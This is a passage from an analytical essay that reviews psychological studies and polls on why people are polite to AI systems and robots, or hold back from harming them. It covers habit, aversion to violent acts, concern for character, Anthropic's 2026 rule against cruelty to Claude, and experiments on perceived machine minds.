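von Schenk and colleagues also sorted participants into types by their choices. With a human partner, 73% belonged to a type that dislikes being ahead and repays kindness, and 11% to a type the researchers call spiteful, which strongly prefers to be ahead. When nobody received the machine's earnings, the spiteful share rose to 55%. The researchers had assigned partners at random, so the groups should have contained similar personalities. The change must come mainly from the situation, and "spiteful" is a harsh word for keeping money that nobody else would get.

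People share less with machines than with other people, so estimating someone's kindness to AI from their kindness to strangers will give too high a figure, at least in the Western samples that make up most of this research. Under the trait account, then, we can't assume that people are as reluctant to harm chatbots as they are to harm one another.

But the lower rate doesn't show that people stop being kind, since they may just see little good in enriching a machine. In a survey that von Schenk and colleagues cite, people rated the idea that machines need or desire money at 26 out of 100, compared with 83 for humans. A generous person has no reason to give money to something that can't enjoy it. The games therefore leave open how people would feel about tormenting a machine.

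The trait account can also explain these reports with a weaker disposition toward kindness, since surveys rarely offer a reward for harm. In that case, people should be willing to harm an AI for a smaller reward than they would require to harm a human.

Something like this may already happen at work. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* that people who worked with robots performed worse than those who worked with humans, especially when pay depended on the team. The researchers attributed this partly to a lack of altruism towards robots and partly to robots exerting no social pressure.

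### Helping a chatbot that makes mistakes

Help is more useful to a machine than money. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 244 people labelled 20 pictures together with a chatbot. The chatbot got the first 12 right and the last 8 wrong, then apologised and blamed the errors on dust, poor cooling and long working hours.

The researchers randomly varied three human-like cues. The chatbot was called either "Jamie", with a picture of a human silhouette, or "AI-Bot-002", with a picture of a robot. It either expressed sadness and self-blame or gave only facts, and it either used emojis or did not.

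Most participants said they were willing to help the chatbot. Their average agreement with a statement about helping it when it was in trouble, for instance by correcting a label, was 3.94 out of 5. Agreement averaged 4.11 when the chatbot sounded upset and 3.76 when it did not, a modest difference. High agreement in both cases fits a general disposition to help. But the item measured only intentions, correcting a label is easy, and the study recruited people who were already comfortable with chatbots.

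People offered less comfort than help. Li and colleagues scored the participants' 976 messages for emotional support from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means none. The typical score, converted back from the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, was about 1.7 for a chatbot with none of the human-like cues and 4.4 for one with all three. If kindness alone decided how people responded, the cues should not have mattered so much.

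Empathy seems to be one reason the cues made participants kinder to the chatbot. Participants' sympathy and compassion averaged 4.77 out of 7 when the chatbot expressed emotion and 3.26 when it did not. Empathy statistically accounted for the effects of the human name and the emotional language on support. Emojis led participants to offer more comfort but did not measurably increase empathy, so some comforting may be more automatic.

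This empathy was a reaction to a particular chatbot, though, and the study didn't measure how empathetic participants were in general. The researchers also measured this empathy after the conversation, so people who had already comforted the chatbot may have concluded that they must have felt for it.

The cues also changed how much of a mind people thought the chatbot had. Participants' average rating of such things as its consciousness, desires and ability to experience emotions was 4.14 out of 7 when it expressed emotion and 2.70 when it did not. The experiment therefore can't show whether people helped because the chatbot prompted their kindness or because they thought it might feel something.

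Some participants' explanations make that distinction even less clear. One wanted to stop the chatbot from being sad but added that it "can't really feel emotions". Another wrote, "The sadness seems real and it seems cruel not to comfort it." Those who refused to comfort it mostly said it was only a program.

### Niceness, fear and other reasons for politeness

People who are polite to AI in everyday use tend to say they do it because it is nice or right. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* describes a December 2024 survey of 510 Americans and 518 Britons by Future, the site's publisher. Among the Americans who used AI, 67% said they were always polite to it. Of these, 82% said this was because it is "nice" to say "please" and "thank you", whether to an AI or a human, and the other 18% were polite in case of an AI uprising. The British results were similar, with 71% always polite, 83%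 of them because it is the right thing to do and 17% out of fear of an uprising.

Of the Americans who were not polite, two-fifths saw no point in it, and the rest wanted to keep their requests short.

Politeness to AI still seems common in Britain. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) also reports that some people apologise to it. Cawley reported that a third of US users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, but these findings don't conflict, because someone who is usually polite to a chatbot can still swear at it after several wrong answers.

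The "nice" answer is close to what the trait account predicts, because it applies whatever the target is. But the survey supports the account only weakly. The percentages for the two reasons add up to 100% in both countries, which suggests that respondents had to choose between them. If so, a person who says "please" because a chatbot might have feelings could not give that reason, and probably chose "nice".

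"Nice" is also the more flattering option, and some of the people who chose the uprising may have been joking. About half of the Americans surveyed used AI, so the 18% is roughly 30 people, and a few joke answers would change the figure.

The share of British users who said they were polite had risen by 11 percentage points in three months. Personality doesn't change that fast, which is a reason not to treat the percentage as a measure of how many Britons are kind. The rise could come from new users or from chance differences between two fairly small samples.

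A deeper problem is that people may not know why they act as they do, or may adjust their reasons afterwards. In the experiment on machine earnings, for example, 42% of participants who had played without learning where the machine's money went said that nobody received it. When von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 people who had no money at stake, only 18% said so. The players apparently preferred to believe that their selfishness had not cost anyone money.

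People who are kind to AI could adjust their explanations in the same way. Someone who has always typed "please" may, when asked why, look for a respectable reason and settle on "it's nice", when in fact they have never considered typing anything else.

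## Habit, dislike of the act and concern for one's own character

People may type "please" to a chatbot out of habit, without being unusually kind or believing that it has feelings. They could also hold back from mistreating a machine because the act itself feels unpleasant, or because they don't want to be the sort of person who does it.

### Manners out of habit

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University began to test whether people apply social rules to computers. In an experiment published in 1994, people took a lesson on a computer and then rated the computer's performance. They gave higher ratings when they answered on that computer than on another one, much as students are more tactful when they evaluate a teacher to her face.

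*Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* lists several similar results. People preferred computers that flattered them. They liked a computer better when it praised other computers than when it praised itself, and they cooperated more with a computer on their own "team", even if the team was defined only by a shared colour.

Nass and Reeves's theory became known as "computers are social actors", or CASA. *Talking body* explains that Reeves and Nass thought people do not automatically distinguish real life from an imitation of it on a screen. A machine that shows human social traits therefore triggers social responses that are "mindless", meaning instinctive or lacking deliberation. The participants used computers every day and many wrote their own programs, so they presumably knew that a low rating could not offend a computer.

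Habit could plausibly explain everyday politeness to AI. It is less clear that habit can explain low intent to harm, because people answering a survey question have a chance to stop and think, and the theory is about what they do when they don't. People also have bad social habits, so those who treat a chatbot like a colleague will sometimes snap at it. Lima and Morisseau point out that, on the CASA view, swearing at an AI assistant differs from swearing at a broken-down car because the assistant mimics human intelligence.

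The main objection is that the effect may have worn off. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the 1994 experiment and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. The original participants had mostly used computers for email and word processing, so a computer that showed any social behaviour was new to them. Heyselaar concluded that the theory might apply only to emerging technology.

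Age differences fit this explanation. According to *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults still do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The proposed reason is that young people have grown used to social cues from computers. But generations also differ in other ways, perhaps including how strictly their parents taught them manners.

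People don't seem to show robots all the courtesies they show humans either. *One size fits all?* used a task that measures social mindfulness, which is consideration for other people's choices. In the usual version, a person picks one item from a set such as three blue pens and a red one. Taking the red pen leaves the next person with no choice of colour. Participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the items and the setting.

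If Heyselaar is right, people should become less polite to chatbots as chatbots become ordinary. The British politeness surveys show little sign of this so far. They found about as many polite users in 2026 as in 2024, although the questions differed. Chatbots also give much stronger social cues than a 1990s desktop computer did, since they hold conversations, apologise and say thank you.

Familiarity with machines might change how people habitually treat them. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposal that people who interact with machines a lot gradually develop separate scripts for them, which replace the human scripts they first applied to machines. For example, someone who has barked commands at a smart speaker for ten years has a firm habit of speaking to it impolitely.

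### Disliking the act and disliking the outcome

Many people would hesitate to hit a lifelike rubber hand with a hammer, even though it would hurt nobody. Psychologists distinguish two reasons for avoiding violence. Outcome aversion is distress at what happens to the victim, so it should disappear when there is no victim. Act aversion is discomfort at doing something that looks harmful, and it can persist when the person knows no one is hurt.

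The psychologist James Blair suggested how dislike of a harmful act could grow out of sympathy for its victims. A child who hits another child sees them cry, which is unpleasant to watch. After this happens often enough, hitting becomes unpleasant in itself. The child needs sympathy to learn this aversion, but the aversion can later work without it.

In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested whether people have such an aversion. They asked one group of their 108 participants to perform five acts of pretend violence. These participants hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under his trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in the assistant's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. The experimenter told them each time that the act was pretend and would cause no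 harm.

A second group watched someone else do the same things. A third group made similar movements without the violence, such as hammering an imaginary nail or cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife.

The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which is how strongly the blood vessels resist blood flow. It equals 80 times the average blood pressure divided by the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute. It rises when the vessels narrow, as they tend to under unpleasant stress. The table shows the average change from each participant's resting level.

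| Group | While thinking about the coming action | Just after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend violence | +75 | +47 |
| Watched pretend violence | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless actions | +29 | −28 |

The people who performed the violence showed significantly more stress than either other group. The difference appeared before the first act, when they had only held the hammer for a minute and thought about using it.

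One objection is that pretend violence makes people picture real violence, and so they are reacting to an imagined victim. Cushman and colleagues reply that those who watched had just as much reason to picture a victim, yet their bodies reacted less. This reply is good but not decisive, because people may imagine an injury more vividly when holding the hammer themselves.

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, used a questionnaire to address the same objection. Some items described harmless acts that look violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor in the neck with a retractable stage knife. Others described witnessing suffering, such as seeing someone step on broken glass. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much each would upset them. They also judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others.

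In the first experiment, with 330 people, condemning the harm correlated with both aversion to the act (0.35) and aversion to the outcome (0.34). But questions about stage knives might have influenced the judgements that came straight after them, so for the second experiment the researchers returned to people who had judged such dilemmas two or three years earlier. The correlations were then 0.31 for acts and only 0.18 for outcomes. In a third experiment, where the key items were hidden among many others, they were 0.49 and 0.15.

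People seem to be averse to the act itself as well as concerned for victims. Dislike of the act rose with sensitivity to suffering, but it still predicted moral judgements after Miller and colleagues controlled for that sensitivity and for general empathy. Picturing a wounded actor therefore doesn't seem to fully explain why people disliked the stage knife. Their fifth experiment varied the act and the expected suffering separately, and each had a large effect of its own.

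It is harder to say how far this dislike of the act protects AI systems, because none of these experiments involved one. The closest case is the baby doll. Feeling stressed also doesn't necessarily stop people. Only one participant in the 2012 study refused to perform any of the acts, although an experimenter had asked the others to perform them, and such a request can override a lot of reluctance.

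The aversion also seems to depend on how violent the movement is. Miller and colleagues mention an experiment in which people's blood pressure rose less when they thought about firing a pretend gun by pulling a string than by pulling the trigger. Cushman and colleagues warn that signing a torture order might not set off the aversion at all, because signing one's name is so ordinary. Typing is just as ordinary, and a user's fingers move in much the same way whether the user is insulting a chatbot or writing a shopping list. Act aversion should therefore deter people from kicking a robot more than from insulting a chatbot.

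Miller and colleagues suggest that people can also develop an aversion to a category of action, such as "murder", and feel it when they merely think of an act by that name. "Torment" could work the same way. Survey respondents who read that word might feel the aversion and answer "very unlikely", then later insult a chatbot without feeling it, because typing the insult doesn't bring the word to mind. That would explain some of the gap between what people say and what they do without assuming that anyone lied.

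### The same abuse of a man and a robot

If people object to an act regardless of its victim, they should condemn it about equally whether someone does it to a human or a machine. Bartneck and Keijsers tested this with two versions of a 2019 hoax film by the studio Corridor Digital, in which engineers bully a humanoid robot until it fights back. The studio had based the computer-generated robot on the movements of a human actor, so the two versions showed the same abuse, with the actor as the victim in one and the robot in the other.

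Fifty-nine people watched the human version and 68 watched the robot version. In 14 of the clips, the bullies kick the victim, knock a box from its grip with a hockey stick, sound an air horn next to its head, call it "completely useless" and eventually shoot it. Participants rated how acceptable each act was on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" (1) to "required" (7).

The average was 2.40 for the human victim and 2.53 for the robot, which puts both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not statistically significant, but with samples this size the true gap could be up to about a third of a point.

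Participants also rated how violent and abusive each act was and how much the bully intended to harm. The higher these ratings were, the less acceptable participants found the act, with correlations above 0.6 in absolute value. No clip was rated much worse for one victim than for the other. Bartneck and Keijsers did not report whether participants saw less intent to harm overall when the victim was a robot.

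Participants may have given similar ratings because they thought bullying is wrong whoever the victim is, or because they saw the robot as humanlike. The researchers favour the second explanation because of the last two clips, where participants rated fighting back as more acceptable when the victim was human (3.74) than when it was a robot (2.99). If participants had been judging only the acts, the researchers argue, these ratings should have matched too.

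That argument is weaker than it looks, because people who saw the robot as humanlike should also have given it much the same right to defend itself. The result therefore fits neither explanation well. The researchers asked participants how much mind they saw in the victim, but reported only that the scale was reliable, not whether it predicted the ratings.

Excluding some participants may also have made the ratings look more alike. The researchers left out 39 people who had seen the film before or found the clips unrealistic, and these people were generally less inclined to see human qualities in non-human things. With everyone included, the averages were 2.41 and 2.61, a difference that came close to statistical significance. The robot also moved exactly like a man, which must have made the ratings more similar, and an AI that people encounter only as text lacks this human likeness.

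### Becoming a cruel person

The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that people have no duties to animals but should still treat them kindly. In his lectures on ethics, he discussed a man who shoots his faithful dog once it is too old to work. According to Kant, the man does not wrong the dog, but he damages his own humane feelings, which he owes to other people. Kant believed that someone who gets used to being cruel to animals will become hard towards humans.

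Kant's argument extends easily to robots because it doesn't depend on what the dog feels. Bartneck and Keijsers mention a version of it in which abusing robots might encourage people to treat humans the same way, since people recognise robots as social actors.

Lima and Morisseau argue that, on this version, rudeness to AI would matter if it led users to behave the same way towards real people, but they think it is unclear whether it does. It might not if users distinguish between AI and people. Some evidence suggests that they do, which gives less reason to expect bad habits to spread from one to the other. Users insulted the chatbot Jabberwacky far more than people insult one another, and Heyselaar's participants no longer treated a computer like a person.

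The philosopher Robert Sparrow's version of the argument doesn't depend on the prediction. As Bartneck and Keijsers summarise it, abusing a robot can be wrong because of what it expresses about the abuser's character. Someone who enjoys making a robot beg for mercy has shown something unpleasant about themselves, even if they treat other people well afterwards.

People are likely to think that harming a robot reflects badly on their character only if they see the act as something like cruelty. If they think of the robot as an appliance, they may feel that they are testing a product. They can be concerned for their character without believing that the machine can suffer, but it probably has to resemble something that can.

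These are arguments about how people should behave, and they may not explain why people actually show restraint. There is little direct evidence that people avoid harming AI for the sake of their own character. Some people who told pollsters they are polite to AI because it is "nice" may have meant that they want to be nice people, but the pollsters didn't ask them about this.

People who expect others to think less of them for abusing a robot have a reason to hold back, so evidence about how observers judge abusers would help. In 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics published a video of employees kicking its robot dog, Spot, to show how well it kept its balance. Many commenters called the kicks abusive. The company has since added a disclaimer to such videos saying that the robot comes to no harm, which addresses concern for Spot but not concern about the character of someone who would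 kick a robot dog.

The matched videos do not show which worry is more common, because participants rated the acts and not the people who committed them. Someone could think that kicking a robot wrongs nobody and still not trust the man who kicked it to look after a child.

### Anthropic's rule against cruelty to Claude

Rules can restrain people who have no interest in Kant and don't believe AI systems have minds. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it was changing its rules partly "to address abusive behavior toward our models". The clause quoted earlier is the last item in the *Usage Policy*'s list of cruel and psychologically harmful conduct, which also includes bullying people and glorifying cruelty to animals.

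*Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its rule against cruelty to Claude is "meant to apply only in extreme cases", where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction, testing and research.

The main penalty is that Claude ends the conversation. Anthropic gave some of its models this ability in August 2025. They use it as a last resort, after refusing and trying to redirect the user several times, and do not use it when someone seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the company does not explicitly mention banning users for cruelty. But under its general terms, Anthropic can suspend or close the account of anyone it suspects of breaking any of its rules.

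A user who is certain that Claude has no mind now has a reason not to torment it, just as a hotel guest has a reason not to smoke in their room whatever they think of passive smoking. If a survey asked this user how likely they were to abuse Claude, they could truthfully answer "very unlikely". Researchers could not infer from that answer how kind the user is or what they think of Claude's mind.

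According to Goa, Anthropic calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" and reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 showed an aversion to harm and something resembling distress in abusive conversations. Goa points out that these are patterns in the model's output, and that Anthropic leaves open whether the model feels anything. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) links the rule against abuse to the company's interest in whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration.

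Many critics reject the idea that there is anything to protect. The A.V. Club headlined its article *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, had objected in an essay published before the rule. Goa reports that he argued that AIs do not feel or suffer, and that Anthropic's reasoning is circular because the company trains Claude on a document that describes its status as uncertain, and so trains it to act as if the uncertainty were real. This is a serious objection to treating Claude's apparent distress as evidence, but a weaker objection to a rule based on precaution, unless one shares Suleyman's confidence that AIs feel nothing.

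Other objections would stand even if Claude's status were uncertain. CubicleZombie (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude*, a summary submitted to the technology site Slashdot, reports concerns that the policy encourages unhealthy emotional attachment to software and interferes with how customers use a product they have paid for. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) also describes a debate about user control. The complaint about customers has some force, since abuse would hurt no one if Claude could not feel it, but the exemptions still allow almost any use that has a purpose.

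Some people have looked for a motive for Anthropic's rule against abusing Claude that is unrelated to Claude's welfare. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* mentions a theory that the company wants better training data, and a Slashdot commenter suggested that cruel data could produce cruel models. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at the AI services firm Sparq whom Goa quotes, defended the rule on similar grounds. He called the debate about consciousness "a trap" and said that AI systems reflect what people put into them. His argument resembles Kant's, but it concerns the machine's character as well as the person's.

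The rule against cruelty to Claude is too new and too narrow to explain why most people report little intention to harm AI. In 2021, Americans were already telling pollsters that sentient AIs should be protected from deliberate cruelty. The rule may still influence later answers, and perhaps not only because users fear losing their accounts. Some users will take a company's ban on cruelty to its product as a hint that the product can suffer. People who at first obeyed the rule without believing that Claude has a mind could come to believe it does because of the rule.

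## Perceived mind as a reason for restraint

According to the perceived-mind account, attributing more experience to an AI makes people more reluctant to harm it, if nothing else changes. If this is right, and Anthropic's rule convinces some users that Claude has a mind, those users should become more reluctant to torment it, even if they have no fear of losing access to Claude.

Correlations can't establish that people hold back from harming a machine because they think it has a mind. In the 2007 mind survey, people said it would be more painful to harm the characters they thought could feel more. But people may credit a robot with feelings because they already like it and want to spare it. To test the claim, researchers have to change the belief by randomly assigning people to get different information about the same machine, and compare how the groups would treat it.

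In the November 2026 AIMS survey, only 17% of US adults said that some current AIs are sentient, so most people can't be holding back because they firmly believe that AIs have feelings. Perceived mind can explain why most people report little intent to harm AI only if a faint suspicion that AIs have feelings has a large effect, or if other signs of mind also discourage harm.

In experiments, researchers rarely ask people how likely they are to mistreat the AI they have just read about. Most ask whether harming it would be wrong, so the answers are only indirect evidence of intent.

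### An assistant that enjoys a breeze

Pauketat and colleagues asked Americans which capacities they associate with sentience, then used the answers to write descriptions of Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In their second experiment, 256 US adults read one of two sets of facts about Corion. In one set, it had no senses, moods or emotions. In the other, it had a wide range of moods and felt "intense pleasure" when a cool breeze blew in.

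Everyone then read the same story, in which Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working. Participants rated Corion's capacities, such as feeling pain and using its senses, from 0 to 100. They also answered two sets of moral questions on seven-point scales. One set, "moral treatment", covers respect for AIs and the wrongness of damaging them, and the other, "scope of justice", covers whether fairness applies to them.

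The facts about feelings raised Corion's average sentience rating from 6 to 69, a rise of 2.91 standard deviations (*d* = 2.91), which is very large for a psychology experiment. Moral treatment rose by only 0.24 standard deviations, about a third of a point on the seven-point scale, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054). Scope of justice rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which was narrowly significant (p = .036).

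If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person who read about the feeling Corion would rate its sentience higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 98% of the time. The first person would show more concern about moral treatment about 57% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

The first experiment tested autonomy with another 254 people. In one version, Corion could turn itself on at any time and had once abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the other, it did nothing unless someone turned it on. The autonomous version raised moral treatment by 0.44 standard deviations and scope of justice by 0.33. It also raised perceived sentience by about 30 points, although none of the facts about Corion concerned feelings. People apparently assume that something with its own goals probably has feelings.

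Because people infer one capacity from the other, Pauketat and colleagues varied both in two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 participants, describing Corion as having both capacities, one or neither. The fourth experiment also dropped the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case participants understood those words differently. The table shows each description's effect in standard deviations. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions of the published test statistics.

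| Description | Experiment | Perceived sentience | Moral treatment | Scope of justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion can feel | 2 | 2.91 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Corion can feel | 3 | 3.36 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Corion can feel | 4 | 2.55 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Corion is autonomous | 1 | 1.30 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Corion is autonomous | 3 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Corion is autonomous | 4 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

In Experiment 4, the facts about feelings raised perceived sentience about ten times as much as the facts about autonomy did, yet the two descriptions had almost the same effect on moral treatment. If people's concern depended only on how much they think an AI can feel, the facts about feelings should have had a much larger effect. The result fits a looser version of the account, in which any sign of a mind increases concern. Experiment 3 gives more support to the stricter version, since feelings had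 nearly twice the effect of autonomy there.

In Experiment 4, people showed clearly less moral concern after reading about the Corion that had neither capacity, but they showed no more concern after reading about the Corion with both than about a Corion with one. Perhaps a single sign of mind is enough to make people hesitate. But no group read a neutral description, so the experiment can't show whether signs of mind raised concern or whether an explicit list of what Corion lacks reduced it. This matters for real chatbots because most people use them without reading any such list.

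Pauketat and colleagues also combined 42 effects from the four experiments in a meta-analysis. The average effect was 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages are a poor measure of moral concern because they include the far larger effects on perceived mind, as well as effects on how threatening people find AI and whether they want to ban some kinds of it. None of the moral effects in the table is above 0.44.

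### When the question is about the same robot

Participants read about Corion, but the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general. A participant could accept that Corion enjoys a breeze, still be sure that ChatGPT feels nothing, and so have little reason to change their mind about how people should treat AIs. The small size of the effect is less surprising than the fact that a short text about one imaginary assistant changed these answers at all. The small effect is therefore weak evidence against the perceived-mind account. Asking whether the boss had wronged Corion would have been a fairer test.

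The jump in perceived sentience may also be less impressive than it looks. People who have just read that Corion has moods will probably say so when asked, just as readers of *Pinocchio* will say the puppet can talk. They can say this without taking the idea seriously enough to feel concern.

*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes two online experiments, with 429 and 677 participants, about a complex social robot named George. Half the participants read that George could detect and show emotions such as happiness, surprise and fear, and half read that he had no emotional abilities. They then read that a Dr Richardson regularly either oiled George's circuits or stabbed a scalpel into the robot's sensors.

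The emotional description made people more inclined to think that George could feel pain. Among those who read about the stabbing, the average rating on a seven-point scale rose from 2.09 to 2.95 in the first experiment and from 1.57 to 2.73 in the second. Reading about the stabbing also raised these ratings, though by less. But the description had no significant effect on how wrong people thought Dr Richardson's behaviour was (p = .51 and p = .50).

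These p-values are weaker evidence against the perceived-mind account than they appear, because they come from averaging the stabbing and the oiling together. If George has feelings, stabbing him should seem worse and oiling him perhaps kinder, and the two changes could cancel out. A better test is whether the emotional description widened the gap between the two acts. It did in both experiments, but the increase was small and not statistically significant (p = .079 and .082), and a further analysis favoured leaving the effect out. A large effect is unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

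Participants condemned the stabbing in both experiments, rating it 2.33 on average in the first and 2.72 in the second, on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). Yet they mostly disagreed that George could feel pain. In the first experiment, Dr Richardson envied George's creator, so participants might have been condemning an attack on a colleague's work. In the second, he had created George himself and was bored with the upkeep, but participants still disapproved. Disapproval therefore doesn't seem to require belief in a robot's pain or an obvious human victim.

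Other experiments have found a stronger role for feeling. Ladak and colleagues describe one by Lee and colleagues in which people gave more moral consideration to robots that could supposedly feel, while the capacity to think and reflect made no difference. The stricter version of the account predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with the effect of Corion's autonomy. The findings may differ because autonomy involves more than thinking, since a being with its own goals can have them thwarted.

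### Sacrificing a robot to save people

People can say that stabbing a robot is wrong without giving anything up. Nijssen and colleagues made the choice harder with moral dilemmas in which participants decided whether to sacrifice an individual, in some cases a robot, to save a group of people. According to Wieringa and colleagues' summary, people were less likely to sacrifice a robot when they attributed emotional states to it. They were also less willing to sacrifice human-like robots than mechanical ones.

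These dilemmas can reveal differences in concern that questions about tormenting a chatbot miss, because almost everyone gives the lowest answer to those questions. The dilemmas give people a good reason to destroy the robot, so even someone quite fond of it might do so. The results are some of the better evidence that perceived feeling affects what people say they would do, as well as what they condemn.

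In these dilemmas, people are somewhat less willing to sacrifice a robot that seems to have emotions, but this doesn't show that most people would let humans die for it. Agreeing to the sacrifice doesn't show a wish to harm the robot either, since the purpose is to save human lives. The dilemmas measure how much weight people give a robot's apparent feelings against human lives, and it is uncertain how well this predicts whether someone would be cruel to a robot for fun.

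### Frank and the hammer

It is also easy to be kind to a hypothetical robot. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked people to hit a real one, a simple bug-shaped device, with a hammer. They varied how lifelike its movements were and whether it came with a story about its personal preferences and experiences, and measured how much people hesitated. They also measured people's empathic concern, their general tendency to feel for others.

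People hesitated more when the robot had a backstory. Those with high empathic concern also hesitated more, and this link was stronger for robots with backstories. In an interview with Lalji (2015), published as *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, Darling said that highly empathetic people "didn't much care about the object when it was just an object", but cared a great deal once it was called Frank and had a backstory.

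This pattern suggests that kind people are disposed to feel concern but need some reason to direct it at a particular object. The prosociality and perceived-mind accounts would then describe two parts of the same process. Kindness alone should have made highly empathetic people hesitate over any robot, named or not, and Frank's story should have increased hesitation about equally in everyone if perceived mind were enough.

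People may have hesitated for reasons other than a belief that the robot has feelings. A name and a history also turn an interchangeable gadget into an individual. Many people would hesitate to cut up a child's favourite teddy bear, though few think it can suffer. People might also pause because the request is strange, or because they don't want to break a robot that somebody took the trouble to introduce. The study measured actual behaviour, which most research on this question does not, but people who hesitate before hitting a robot may still hit it.

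An earlier experiment by Bartneck and colleagues used no backstory. According to Ladak and colleagues, it found that people were less destructive towards a more intelligent robot when an experimenter told them to destroy it. Intelligence is part of agency rather than experience, so this result also suggests that perceived agency, and not only perceived feeling, makes people less willing to harm a machine. But people may also have held back because the more intelligent robot looked more expensive.

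Ladak and colleagues also mention evidence that people abuse AIs more the more human-like the AIs are. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that perceived mind restrains people, unless some abusers want a target that reacts. A user who enjoys humiliating a chatbot presumably enjoys it more when the chatbot sounds hurt.

### Choosing which of two AIs to spare

Frank's story changed several things at once, as making something more human-like usually does. A conjoint experiment can separate their effects. Market researchers use this design to find out, for instance, how much buyers value a phone's battery compared with its camera. They show people pairs of products with randomly mixed features and ask which they prefer. Over thousands of choices, differences in the other features average out, so researchers can estimate the effect of each one.

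Ladak and colleagues asked 1,163 US participants to each compare 13 pairs of "artificial beings" and choose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. For example, one being might be highly autonomous, very cooperative and used in scientific experiments, while the other had a human-like body and served as a companion. The study covered 11 features, but each participant saw only seven, to keep the task manageable.

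The researchers described the beings' behavior without saying whether the beings felt anything. In the table, for example, a being could "express" emotions, but it was never described as having them. Participants who thought that machines cannot feel could therefore answer without pretending otherwise.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose a being with the highest level of a feature than one with the lowest.

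| Feature | Effect |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body (compared with no body) | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Is highly intelligent (compared with somewhat) | 8.4 |

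The eleventh feature was the being's purpose. People chose social companions 8 to 12 points more often than beings built for business, entertainment or experiments. By comparison, beings that never acted on moral judgements were chosen in about 38% of their comparisons, and those that did so to a great extent were chosen in about 62%.

All 11 features had an effect, and the strong showing of emotional expression supports the perceived-mind account. The rest of the ranking supports it less. If people mainly wanted to spare beings that can suffer, an AI that tries to avoid damage should have done very well, because avoiding injury is one of the clearest outward signs of pain. It gained only about half as much as an AI with a sense of right and wrong. (Some participants may have thought of a robot vacuum cleaner that stops at the top of the stairs, which suggests good programming more than pain.)

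Ladak and colleagues think that people see AI as a threat and so give the most moral consideration to AIs that show good intentions. This would explain why four of the top five features make an AI a better companion for humans. But someone who reads that a being has a conscience may also imagine that it feels guilt. The researchers didn't ask how much feeling participants saw in each being, so the data can't rule out that perceived feeling also influenced their answers.

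A human-like body mattered even when the same table listed the being's emotions and other abilities. A robot-like body was worth only 6.6 points. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people might favour things that look like them. In a follow-up with 20 new participants, almost half said they had chosen beings that seemed more human. Chatbots can express emotions and cooperate, but they have no body, so they lack one of the stronger sources of concern.

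Participants had to choose one of the two beings, so the results show which targets people would spare first but not how reluctant they are to harm any of them. The same is true of the results of the 2007 mind survey.

### The gap between feeling and moral concern

Absolute ratings in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* help fill that gap. Participants rated each entity from 0 to 100, and ChatGPT scored level with a rock on the ability to feel pleasure and pain. The moral patiency score combined how wrong participants thought it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern they thought it deserved.

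The 14 AIs' experience scores ranged from 5 for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to 17 for Jennie, a lifelike robot puppy that keeps people company. An adult human scored 97. On moral patiency, the Roomba scored 18 and Jennie 36, and every AI ranked below an ant.

People therefore show some moral concern for machines that they think feel almost nothing. One of the study's statistical models shows how much. For the AIs, it predicts

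moral patiency ≈ 17 + 0.43 × experience + 0.20 × agency

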